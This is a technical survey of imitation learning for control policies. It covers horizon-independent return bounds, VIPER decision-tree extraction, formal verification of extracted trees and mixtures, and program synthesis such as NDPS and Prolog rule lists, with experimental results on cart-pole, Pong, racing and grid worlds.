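Their theorem covers a deterministic teacher that belongs to the student's policy class Π. Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the student learns from n complete runs of the teacher. With probability at least 1 − δ,

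```
return gap ≤ 8 * R * log(2*|Π|/δ) / n
```

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. (Similar results hold for infinite classes.) For a million policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, about 14,000 runs guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts runs that contain any disagreement, rather than single steps. Until the first disagreement, the student and the teacher behave identically, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same along the student's runs as along the teacher's. Drift therefore no longer matters, and if that probability is q, the gap is at most Rq, however badly the student does after the first disagreement. Minimising the logarithmic loss fits the distribution of whole runs, which keeps q small without a factor of T.

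The older bound still holds. If only the per-step error rate ε is known, q can be as large as Tε, and Foster and colleagues confirm that the resulting bound is tight in general. Their improvement is to show that fewer runs are needed to make q small.

The horizon disappears only under certain conditions:

- R must not grow with T. If every step can pay 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T, which is still better than T².
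- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as nearly all practical policies do. With a separate policy for every step, log|Π| itself grows with T, and DAgger can have a real advantage.
- If the teacher acts at random, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. When every step can pay 1, the number of runs needed can then grow as T².

Under the theorem's conditions, querying the teacher interactively does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method, including DAgger, has a return gap of at least a constant times T/n when the reward per step can be as high as 1. In their experiments, the return gap hardly changed with the horizon in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it grew in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed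 a more complex teacher.

Later work has found settings in which interaction does help. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead of complete runs. Their variant of DAgger labels one state per round, and its guarantee is better than that of plain copying if a query costs much less than R/u times the cost of a recorded state. With R = 1,000 and u = 1, a query could cost a hundred times as much as a recorded state and still be worthwhile. On several of four simulated robot tasks, the variant matched or outperformed plain copying while using half as many labels.

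Noise in the teacher's actions makes a larger difference. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) considers a teacher that occasionally takes a random action, and a student that should match the teacher without its slips. A teacher that slips on 5% of steps completes a 100-step run without a slip only about once in 170 attempts. The paper proves that when the student learns only from recorded runs, the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. Querying the noisy teacher at the student's own states reduces this to polynomial growth, and in some cases removes the dependence on the horizon.

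*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from several teachers. It shows that a common objective for training on the student's own outputs can favour a wrong opening when the output is long, even though the objective ranks complete answers correctly.

These results mainly concern discrete actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable systems.

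### Students that cannot represent the teacher

Extraction usually breaks the assumption that the student's class contains the teacher. A tree with 80 nodes can rarely match a large network everywhere, and more data cannot remove the resulting error. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, call this misspecification error. They argue that since such a student must make some mistakes, it has to interact with the environment to learn which ones reduce return the most. The assumption is more plausible when a large network copies a short program.

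If no student in the class matches the teacher exactly, the error can again grow with the horizon T. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the trained student with the best student in the class. They measure each student's distance from the teacher by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over runs. With the logarithmic loss, the trained student's distance can be larger than the best student's by a factor proportional to T. They prove that no method that adds up losses step by step can avoid such a factor in general. A different estimator avoids it but is impractical because it has to solve a nested optimisation over whole runs.

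Viano and colleagues propose that the student learn the teacher's action values, Q, instead of its actions. When several actions are equally good, the teacher's choices among them may be intricate even though Q is simple. If the student can represent Q, their algorithm comes close to the teacher's return by querying the teacher during the student's own runs. They also prove that recorded runs alone are not enough without stronger assumptions. In experiments with a teacher network 64 units wide, the method's lead over DAgger and plain copying was largest for the narrowest students.

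The student's class must be able to represent the teacher's action values here. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the class does not contain the teacher's policy, even direct access to the teacher's Q does not improve the guarantee. Trees may represent these values poorly. Li and colleagues used recorded data to fit trees of up to 63 nodes to a teacher's action values on cart-pole, and none averaged a return above 26.4. Trees that copied the teacher's actions reached 190.8, and the teacher scored 200.0. The experiment does not separate the effect of small trees from that of recorded data.

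### Averages and rare states

All these guarantees bound an average over starting states and the randomness of the environment. Some also limit the probability of an accident. If at most a fraction q of runs contain any disagreement between student and teacher, the student's crash probability exceeds the teacher's by at most q. Rohatgi and colleagues give an exact version for environments whose state records the full history. In these environments, the worst return gap over all reward functions with totals between 0 and 1 equals the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event, such as a crash.

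If q is 0.001, the student may still crash once in a thousand runs. Even q = 0 does not establish safety from every allowed start. A student could copy the cart's tree everywhere except at exactly x = 0.9, where it outputs +1.2. A starting position drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 equals 0.9 with probability zero, so fidelity is 100% and the return gap is zero, but the tree's safety guarantee is false for this student. DAgger would not fix the fault, because with probability one no training run reaches x = 0.9.

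## Decision trees extracted from networks and verified afterwards

A decision tree that copies a network usually inherits no proof, because the network has none. But if the tree is simple enough to verify directly, the proof holds however badly the tree matches the network. Bastani and colleagues based their extraction method, VIPER, on this idea. The network serves as a teacher, which only makes a good tree easier to find. On cart-pole, an earlier method that trained trees without a teacher averaged a return of 104.3 after 200,000 runs, while VIPER reached the maximum of 200 with a tree of three nodes.

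### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER follows DAgger's loop but gives each state a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) - (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)
```

V and Q are the teacher's values, so the weight is the return lost by taking the worst action once and then following the teacher. In cart-pole, the weight is small when the pole is upright and still, because the teacher can correct any single push, and large when the pole is about to fall, because one wrong push ends the run.

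After each round of collecting and labelling states, VIPER draws a training set from all the data so far, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. It then fits a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time.

Sampling by weight has the same average effect as penalizing each mistake in proportion to its weight, and it works with unmodified CART. The resulting trees were much smaller than those from DAgger, which counts all mistakes equally. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

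For teachers that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as Q, so the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. With two actions, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a weight of 4.6, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a weight of 0.4. This weight measures how strongly the network favours one action, which may differ from how much the choice affects the return.

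### A closer copy that earns less

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements can mislead. Here is a version with specific numbers. An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −9 to 9, and it has 30 steps. At −8 there is a side exit, which the agent takes by choosing "down", and it pays 30. The right end of the corridor pays 29.5 and the left end pays nothing. The teacher walks left to −8 and takes the exit. The student's class contains just two policies:

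| Student | Decisions that match the teacher's | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The first student makes a single mistake, walking past the exit, and loses the whole reward. The second disagrees with the teacher at almost every step, but the teacher could still turn round and reach the exit in time until the last disagreement, so only that one reduces the reward, by 0.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that the exact loss, V(s) − Q(s, student's action), ranks the two students correctly.

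VIPER's weight is cruder because it uses the worst action in place of the student's action. In this example, choosing an unavailable action ends the run with no reward, and "down" is unavailable everywhere except at −8. The weight is therefore 30 at every position from −8 to 8, and the weighted count still favours the student that earns nothing. The weight helps in states where no action does much harm, but not in states where one action is disastrous and the others are equally good.

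### What the return theorem covers

The paper's theorem concerns Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with these weights and a convex loss. Let ε be the average weighted loss of the best policy in the student's class, on the states from all rounds. With high probability, one of the policies that Q-DAgger produces has a return gap of at most Tε plus a term that hardly grows with the horizon T. DAgger's bound is uTε, where ε is unweighted and u is the largest drop in return that a single mistake can cause in any state. In cart-pole, u can be as large as T. Q-DAgger's bound is that large only if the student makes mistakes in the critical states.

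Like DAgger's guarantee, the theorem requires a no-regret learner. CART is not one, so the bound does not cover any tree that VIPER produces, and Bastani and colleagues call the version with CART a heuristic. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of the product of T and the largest weight. For cart-pole, where both are 200, that is over a billion rounds, while VIPER ran for 80 in Atari Pong. The returns reported for the trees are averages over test runs.

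### Toy Pong: a fault that the network did not share

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. Their network achieved a perfect score of 250, and so did the 31-node decision tree that VIPER extracted from it.

The ball moves in straight lines and the tree's actions are constants, so one step of the game is a linear formula in each of finitely many regions, and the proof needs no approximation. Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball starts in the top half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1. The screen is 20 units high, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. If it always returns to the top half within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from there, and the player never loses. They used Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a starting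 state from which the ball does not return in that time.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the extracted decision tree makes the paddle oscillate, and the paddle can miss the ball. The original network does not fail from this start, so extraction introduced the fault, which perfect test scores had not exposed. The network may have other faults that the researchers could not rule out.

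They tried two repairs. In the first, they found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action and added a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. In the second, they kept the tree and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the player never loses after either repair. The first proof applies to a new policy in the original game, while the second applies to the original tree in an easier game and is useful only to someone who can change the environment.

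A person had to read the tree to find the first repair, a step that *VESPA* automates. When its verifier finds unsafe states, *VESPA* traces them back to earlier states and starts half of the next training runs from those. In a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the verifier could not prove for any of 12 initial trees that the car reaches the hilltop from every start. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof that the car arrives within 200 steps, compared with 46 when training did not use the counterexamples. These trees were trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than extracted from networks, but the repair method does not depend on where a tree comes from.

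### Cart-pole: a proof for ten steps

In the cart-pole experiment, the cart had to move to the right without letting the pole fall. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under the linearised physics, the pole stays up for ten steps whenever all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. Ten steps last 0.2 seconds in the standard version of the task, and a full run in these experiments has 200 steps.

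*VESPA* used VIPER to extract 21 trees for the standard task, in which the cart must also stay on its track, but could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. It then simulated 100 million random starts for each tree and found actual failures in 20 of the 21. Three trees averaged at least 490 out of a possible 500 and were provably safe for ten steps. One of these three failed from 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 random starts has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. These trees came from a different teacher and task, so their failures do not contradict the original proof.

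### Changing the teacher to obtain stability

Next, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance the pole without moving right, and hoped to prove the extracted tree stable. The tree had a perfect return of 200 but was not stable. A more accurate copy would not have helped, because the network was not stable either. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so a policy that lets it sway forever gets the same return as one that brings it to rest.

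They therefore changed the teacher to an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a classical method that uses a model of the system to plan actions that keep a chosen penalty low. It guarantees stability, at least for a linear approximation of the physics. VIPER extracted a tree from this teacher with one test and two leaves, each holding a linear formula instead of a constant action.

The iLQR guarantee did not carry over to the tree, so the researchers had to prove stability again. Near the target only one leaf is active, so the tree acts as a single linear law. They looked for a quadratic Lyapunov function V for this law, and then for the largest ρ such that V decreases at every state with V(s) ≤ ρ. They used sum-of-squares optimisation, which requires polynomial equations, so they replaced the cart-pole physics with a degree-5 Taylor approximation. The main computation took 3.9 seconds.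 The region it found contains every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of the target. Checking states one small cell at a time, the only approach they knew for networks, covered 10⁻¹⁵ of that region's volume in over ten minutes.

Bastani and colleagues take the region of attraction of the linear law and keep the part where the tree uses that leaf. This step needs an extra condition, because a trajectory can start in this part and leave it on the way to the target, and the tree then applies its other formula. To rule this out, the set V(s) ≤ ρ has to lie entirely inside the leaf's region, because a trajectory cannot leave such a set while V is decreasing.

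### Robustness in Atari Pong

Checking local robustness requires no model of the game, so it could be done in Atari Pong itself. The teacher plays from images, while the 769-node tree uses seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Each leaf covers a box of states. For a given state, a small linear program computes the distance to each box where the tree takes a different action, and the smallest distance is the radius within which the action cannot change.

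For five random states in Pong, the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each computation took under 3 seconds. The larger tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It also computed the radius only to within 0.1, while the tree method was accurate to 0.00001.

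This comparison is weak evidence about how trees and networks compare today. Reluplex dates from 2017, and later network verifiers are much faster. It also checked a separate network that the researchers trained on the seven numbers, rather than the tree's teacher. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures verification times only for networks, on the grounds that trees need different software and the times would not be comparable.

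### Are trees easy to verify?

Decision trees are easy to verify for a single decision, since a tree with 100 leaves gives the verifier at most 100 boxes to check, each with one known action. Verification is harder when the tree controls a system over many steps. If the set of possible states crosses a threshold in the tree, it splits into parts that receive different actions, and each part can split again at the next step. A tree with ℓ leaves can therefore produce up to ℓᵏ sets after k steps. VIPER's Pong tree has 385 leaves, which allows about 7 × 10²⁵ sets after ten steps, although most combinations never occur.

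Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that deciding whether a system controlled by a decision tree reaches its goal within a given time, without entering an unsafe state, is PSPACE-complete. This makes the problem at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and probably harder. It remains PSPACE-complete even if the chosen action alone determines how the state changes. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, as it is for networks.

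Trees are in one respect harder to analyze in a control loop than networks, because a tree can assign opposite actions to two nearly identical states on either side of a threshold. A network with a continuous output usually gives similar actions in similar states, so a set of nearby states tends to stay together as the loop runs.

Schilling and colleagues also address a gap in checks that look only at separate time steps. A drone can leave its safe corridor just after one check and be back before the next. Their method encloses all the motion between two decisions, using polynomials with error bounds, and then splits the enclosure at the tree's thresholds. If every new set eventually lies inside earlier ones, the result holds for all time. They report these sizes and times for trees distilled from networks:

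| System | Nodes | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (drone) | 177 | 84 seconds |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 9 | 113 seconds |
| Acrobot, second tree | 7 | 101 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 seconds |
| MountainCar | 9 | 7 seconds |

The drone's tree is about twenty times larger than either Acrobot tree, yet it took less time to verify. In the researchers' experience, verification time depends mainly on how often the reachable states fall on both sides of a threshold where the action changes. Tree size matters less because many leaves share an action or are never reached.

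Their cart-pole tree, which Schilling and colleagues print in their slides, uses only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω:

```
if θ <= -0.014:      u = -1
elif ω <= -0.201:    u = -1
else:                u = 1
```

They proved that this tree keeps the angle within ±0.06 forever. This property is narrower than the one in *VESPA*, which also counts running off the track as a failure. They could not verify a tree for the harder task in which the pole starts hanging down.

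For the drone, they compare their result with an earlier proof about the teacher network. That proof had to divide the starting states into 16 subsets, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no such division, and the longest time the paper reports for it is 6.5 minutes. This advantage depends on software designed for trees. When the researchers gave the same problems to a general tool for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, it stopped making progress the first time it had to split a set.

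Verification can run out of memory before it runs out of time. *VESPA* represents reachable states as boxes, which a tree's thresholds can split without approximation. At each step, the boxes typically grow beyond the true states by no more than 0.02% of their width, but a box that barely overlaps a threshold is still split in two. The researchers tried to repair cart-pole trees of depth 7, which have at most 128 leaves. Repair increased the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but 40 of 48 attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average return also fell, from 496 to 423.

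The environment can add more to verification time than the tree does. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer communicating drones on a grid. Verifying the trees took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, even though the trees for five and seven drones had the same depth. Raising the depth limit from 15 to 20 increased the size of each tree from about 1,800 decision nodes to 4,200 and made verification take 71% longer, while agreement with the network rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%.

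Some policies add up the scores of many trees and choose the action with the highest total. Twenty trees with 256 leaves each allow 256²⁰ combinations of leaves, though again few of them matter. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) works out the policy's choices only for the states reached so far. This approach settled 27 of 30 benchmark problems within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On one of the larger problems it took 24 minutes, compared with over three hours for the method in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which groups similar states. Size was again a poor predictor of verification time. Two policies for the same planning task both had 20 trees of depth 8, but one took 8 seconds to verify and the other 138.

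### Why some trees have to be large

Harder control tasks can require trees far larger than those in most of these proofs. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no verification of this tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited extracted trees to 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as VIPER's tree. These trees performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks, but in half-cheetah and a walking task their returns were much lower.

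A tree's size also depends on which inputs it can test. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the network on only 78.2% of states when they tested the drones' raw observations. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised the match to 97.9% at the same depth. The verifier then has to compute every feature from its own model of the environment, including features that depend on recent history, which enlarged the state space for each drone by up to 12%.

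Sometimes the teacher's particular choices make it hard to extract a small tree. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking game for which a model checker, a tool that explores a system's possible states, computed a policy. The tree for this policy had 15 layers, and no small tree could reproduce it, partly because the policy chose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The researchers then allowed tests such as "this fruit has the most left" and searched for any policy that met the requirement and had a small tree. Within a minute they found one that picks whichever fruit is most plentiful. Both changes were needed, and a student that must copy one fixed teacher cannot search for other policies. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, avoids the problem by searching for trees directly, and notes that imitating a network may give no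 guarantee about the quality or size of the result.

### Mixtures of trees

Ordinary trees can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several small trees, called experts, with a gate that computes a linear score for each expert. In a grid where the best action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on, VIPER needed a tree of 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while a mixture of two experts needed a single linear test regardless of grid size.

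The gate normally turns its scores into weights with an exponential function and averages the experts' outputs. SMT solvers handle exponentials badly, so Vasic and colleagues verify a version that uses only the expert with the highest score. The exponential function never changes which score is highest, so the solver can compare the linear scores directly. On cart-pole, the best such mixture reduces to a single rule:

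```
if 2.18*position + 7.22*velocity + 20.64*angle + 25.33*angular_velocity > -1:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

The mixture agreed with the network on over 99% of states, compared with 97% for the best VIPER tree. In a lunar landing task, the best mixture of this kind had a return of over 260, compared with about 215 for the best VIPER tree.

Verification takes longer as the number of experts grows. Vasic and colleagues proved the same ten-step property of linearised cart-pole that Bastani and colleagues had used. This took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than their depth did, because the solver has to consider at every step which linear score is highest. Diagonal boundaries also cut boxes into shapes that are not boxes, so *VESPA*'s exact splitting no longer applies.

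## Programs synthesised from a neural teacher

A decision tree picks an action by comparing current measurements with thresholds. A program can also add up past errors, search for a path through a maze, or apply one rule to every object of a given kind. Some policies are much shorter as programs than as trees, but good programs are hard to find because a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely and there is no gradient to follow. Program synthesis automatically searches for a program that meets a requirement, which with a neural teacher is to act as the network does.

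### Languages, sketches and NDPS

The search is over programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language with only operations useful for the task. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues designed one for policies that read a history of sensor values. Its programs can look up an earlier reading, do arithmetic, and combine consecutive readings into one number, such as their sum.

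Even a small language contains far too many programs to try, so a person also supplies a sketch, which is a program with holes. For a simulated racing car, the sketch says that the policy is a PID controller or a choice between several:

```
if [condition on the sensors]:  u = PID controller with constants [a, b, c]
else:                           u = another controller, or another "if"
```

The search fills in the conditions, the sensors and the constants. The person who wrote the sketch already knew that PID control suits cars.

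Verma and colleagues' algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs from the sketch, fit their constants to the network's actions, race each program, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Race the current program for a lap and ask the network what it would have done at each point. Add these answers to the data.
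4. List program structures similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and fit their constants. Choose the program whose actions are closest to the network's on all the data.
5. Race the new program. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising, then return the last program that improved it.

Step 3 borrows DAgger's idea. NDPS normally fits constants with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the constants affect the error and uses it to choose the next values to try. NDPS comes with no bound on the return gap.

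### Racing results

Verma and colleagues tested NDPS in the racing simulator TORCS on an easier track, CG-Speedway-1, and a harder one, Aalborg. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds:

| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
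| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without step 3 | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| NDPS without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The programs are slower than the network, especially on Aalborg. The one that controls acceleration there uses two of the 29 sensors:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40
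error = target - rpm
u = 3.97*error + 0.01*(sum of last 5 errors) + 48.79*(previous_rpm - rpm)
```

It aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.

The programs were also better than their teachers in some ways. Their steering varied about a quarter as much as the networks'. When Verma and colleagues blocked the same two sensors half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and the program after 1,976. On four tracks not used in training, every network crashed and every program finished. The sketch probably explains much of this, because it limits the programs to a few PID controllers, which cannot express jerky steering that happens to work on one track.

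Those results come from test drives, but Verma and colleagues also proved two kinds of property with symbolic tools. The first kind limits sudden changes. If the engine-speed readings over the last few steps changed by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This bound can be checked by hand. The last term of the program can change by at most 0.293, a switch between the two targets adds at most 0.161, and everything else adds 0.024, for a total of less than 0.48. The second kind bounds the commands themselves, for example between −54.53 and 53.03 for acceleration. Verma and colleagues concede that these bounds are of little use here, because the simulator cuts the commands off at much narrower limits.

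Both properties concern the program alone. They involve no model of the car, so they leave open whether it stays on the track.

### The distillation gap

The distillation gap is the return gap that remains after extraction. On CG-Speedway-1 it was 2.6% of the teacher's average reward per step, and on Aalborg 23%. It has three parts:

```
return(teacher) - return(found program)
  =  return(teacher)         - return(best program)
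  +  return(best program)    - return(closest program)
  +  return(closest program) - return(found program)
```

The best program is the one in the language with the highest return, and the closest program is the one that imitates the teacher most accurately. The first line is the loss from restricting the policy to the language. It can be negative, because a program may outperform its teacher. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) uses "representation gap" for a student's inability to represent the teacher's policy. The second line is the loss from aiming for imitation instead of return, as in the corridor where the closer copy earned nothing. The third line is the effect of an incomplete search.

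A richer language helps only with the first part, and it can make the third worse. In a cart-pole experiment by Verma and colleagues, the network scored 197.5 and the NDPS program scored 143.2. A program in the same language scored 183.2 when they fitted the constants with an SMT solver instead of Bayesian optimisation. The language therefore accounts for at most 14 of the 54 points that the first program lost.

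### A rule list in Prolog

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) goes beyond imitation by editing the extracted program to raise its return. The program is written in Prolog, whose programs consist of logical rules. A rule can contain variables, as in "move in direction D if D leads to the key".

The main test is a small grid world. The agent must pick up a key in one room, open a door and reach a goal in the other room. It loses 0.01 per step and earns 1 at the goal. Only 16,944 states are reachable, so the method can record the network's preferred action in every one. It then builds an ordered list of rules greedily, choosing each rule by how many of the remaining states it covers and how often it matches the network's action in those it covers. The first rule that applies decides the action, and a default rule applies when no other rule does.

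The editing stage tries adding, reordering and deleting rules. It accepts an edit only if the exact return rises by at least a fixed amount τ. With a known model and finitely many states, the return needs no test runs, because the values satisfy one linear equation per state:

```
V(s) = reward(s) + γ * (expected V at the next state)
```

Solving these equations gives the return, apart from rounding error. Each accepted edit raises the return by at least τ, and the return cannot exceed the optimum, so the process must stop. It may stop at a program that a combination of edits would improve but no single edit would.

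Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks fully and stopped another fifteen early. The method extracted a six-rule program with the optimal return of 0.8122 from every fully trained network, without edits. Programs from the undertrained networks typically scored about 0.60. After at most two edits, fourteen of these fifteen programs reached the optimum and the last reached 0.8108, although according to the paper's abstract all fifteen reached the optimum. All fifteen edited programs outperformed their teachers, by 0.10 on average, but matched their teachers' actions in only about 71% of the states visited.

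Every edited program also reaches the goal within 120 steps with probability 1. There are finitely many starting layouts, each with positive probability, so this guarantee covers every layout in this grid world. The calculation needs only a table of actions, and Garrido-Merchán ran it on the networks too. A proof therefore does not depend on the Prolog form, which here makes the policy easier to edit.

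### The advantage-gap certificate

The bound on return from fidelity alone, 2·R_max·ε/(1−γ)², charges every disagreement the largest possible loss. Garrido-Merchán replaces that worst case with the actual stakes at each state. The starting point is the version of the performance-difference identity that follows the teacher's run and uses the student's advantages. Taking absolute values gives

```
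|return(teacher) - return(student)|
  ≤ expected sum of γ^t * |A_student(s_t, teacher's action)|
    along the teacher's run
```

States where the two agree contribute nothing, and disagreements between nearly equal actions contribute little. Here the teacher always takes the network's most likely action. Typical values over the fifteen runs of each kind were:

| Program | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference |
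|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From undertrained networks, unedited | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| From undertrained networks, edited | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

The worst-case bounds are uninformative because no policy in this task can have a return above 1. For the fully trained networks, the certificate is tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

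The certificate equals the actual difference in the first row because the teacher's action was never better than the student's where they disagreed. All the terms therefore have the same sign, and taking absolute values doesn't change the size of their sum. It also means the student had the higher return, so the 0.073 is a gain. In the second row, some disagreements help and others hurt, and the certificate is twice the actual difference.

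The certificate also requires the student's value at every state the teacher visits, and computing those values means solving the same equations that give the return. Anyone who can compute the certificate can therefore compute the student's and teacher's returns directly and subtract. The certificate is more useful for diagnosis, since it shows which disagreements between the two policies matter.

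### Rules that transfer to other grid sizes

A second experiment used DoorKey, a similar task in which the agent can turn, move forward, pick things up and toggle doors. Garrido-Merchán extracted programs on an 8 × 8 grid and ran them unchanged on two other sizes. The comparison included decision trees with two kinds of input. Relational trees could test facts such as "facing the key", while coordinate trees could test only the row and column of each object. The average returns (leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of runs) were:

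| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Relational tree (VIPER) | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Coordinate tree (VIPER) | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" means something different on a grid of another size. The coordinate trees also needed a median of 387 leaves, compared with 14 for the relational trees and nine rules for the Prolog programs. The relational trees transferred as well as the Prolog rules did, so the transfer was due to the relational inputs, and using Prolog made little difference.

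One of the programs has eight rules:

```
1. if a path to the goal exists:           follow it
2. if facing the key:                      pick it up
3. if facing the door and carrying a key:  toggle the door
4. if facing the door:                     toggle the door
5. if a path to the key exists:            follow it
6. if a path to the door exists:           follow it
7. if the way ahead is blocked:            turn right
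8. otherwise:                              toggle
```

Rule 3 is redundant, because rule 4 does the same thing in more cases. Rule 4 also looks like a mistake. If toggling a locked door without the key has no effect, an agent that starts facing the door will toggle it forever. Such starts are rare on a large grid, so the average return could easily be near the maximum despite this failure.

The list is short partly because "follow a path" stands for a shortest-path search that Garrido-Merchán wrote by hand. The method determined when to use this search but could not have synthesised it.

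### Cart-pole and the number of rules

Cart-pole has no objects or paths to refer to, so the rules there can only compare the four measurements with thresholds. Averaged over six settings for the number of thresholds, the rule lists scored 76 points less than VIPER's trees, and they lost for all fifteen teachers. (The teachers had no Q-values, so this version of VIPER weighted states by how strongly the network preferred its first choice to its second.)

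Most of that deficit comes from lists with few thresholds. The lists with the most thresholds scored 479.6 out of a possible 500, so a tree could have beaten them by at most 20.4 points. A readable list of nine rules, with one threshold per measurement, agreed with the network on about 90% of states but scored only about 210.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the loss to the form of the rule list, which cannot share tests between rules as a tree does. But the paper shows that lists with long enough rules can express any policy that is constant on each cell of the threshold grid, including every tree that uses the same thresholds. The greedy construction, which adds at most three conditions to a rule, may cause as much of the loss.

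The paper also bounds how closely such lists can match the network. Dividing each of d inputs into B intervals gives a grid of Bᵈ cells. Under mild conditions on the network's decision boundary, the best list's disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B as B grows. When the boundary is diagonal, the disagreement cannot shrink faster than that.

Suppose the network chooses action 1 when x₁ ≥ x₂ and action 0 otherwise, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dividing each input into B equal intervals produces a grid of cells, some of which the diagonal cuts in half. A list that assigns one action to each cell must get half of each cut cell wrong, for a total error of 1/(2B), so an error of 1% requires B = 50. The boundary then crosses 50 cells with two inputs, 125,000 with four, and about 8 × 10¹¹ with eight.

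The abstract presents this growth, B to the power d − 1, as a lower bound on the number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. In this example, 99 rules are enough for any number of inputs:

```
if x1 >= 0.98:    action = 1
elif x2 >= 0.98:  action = 0
elif x1 >= 0.96:  action = 1
elif x2 >= 0.96:  action = 0
...and so on down to 0.02, then action = 1
```

A boundary that depends on every input may well require exponentially many rules, but the proof does not show this. One rule is enough here if the language allows the test x₁ ≥ x₂.

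### Language models as teachers

An exact acceptance test works equally well whoever proposes the edits. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weak grid-world programs to Claude, an Anthropic language model. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition that left the agent stranded beside the door. Its four proposed edits all passed the test and brought all three programs to the optimum. The random search had needed 65, 98 and 57 evaluations to do the same.

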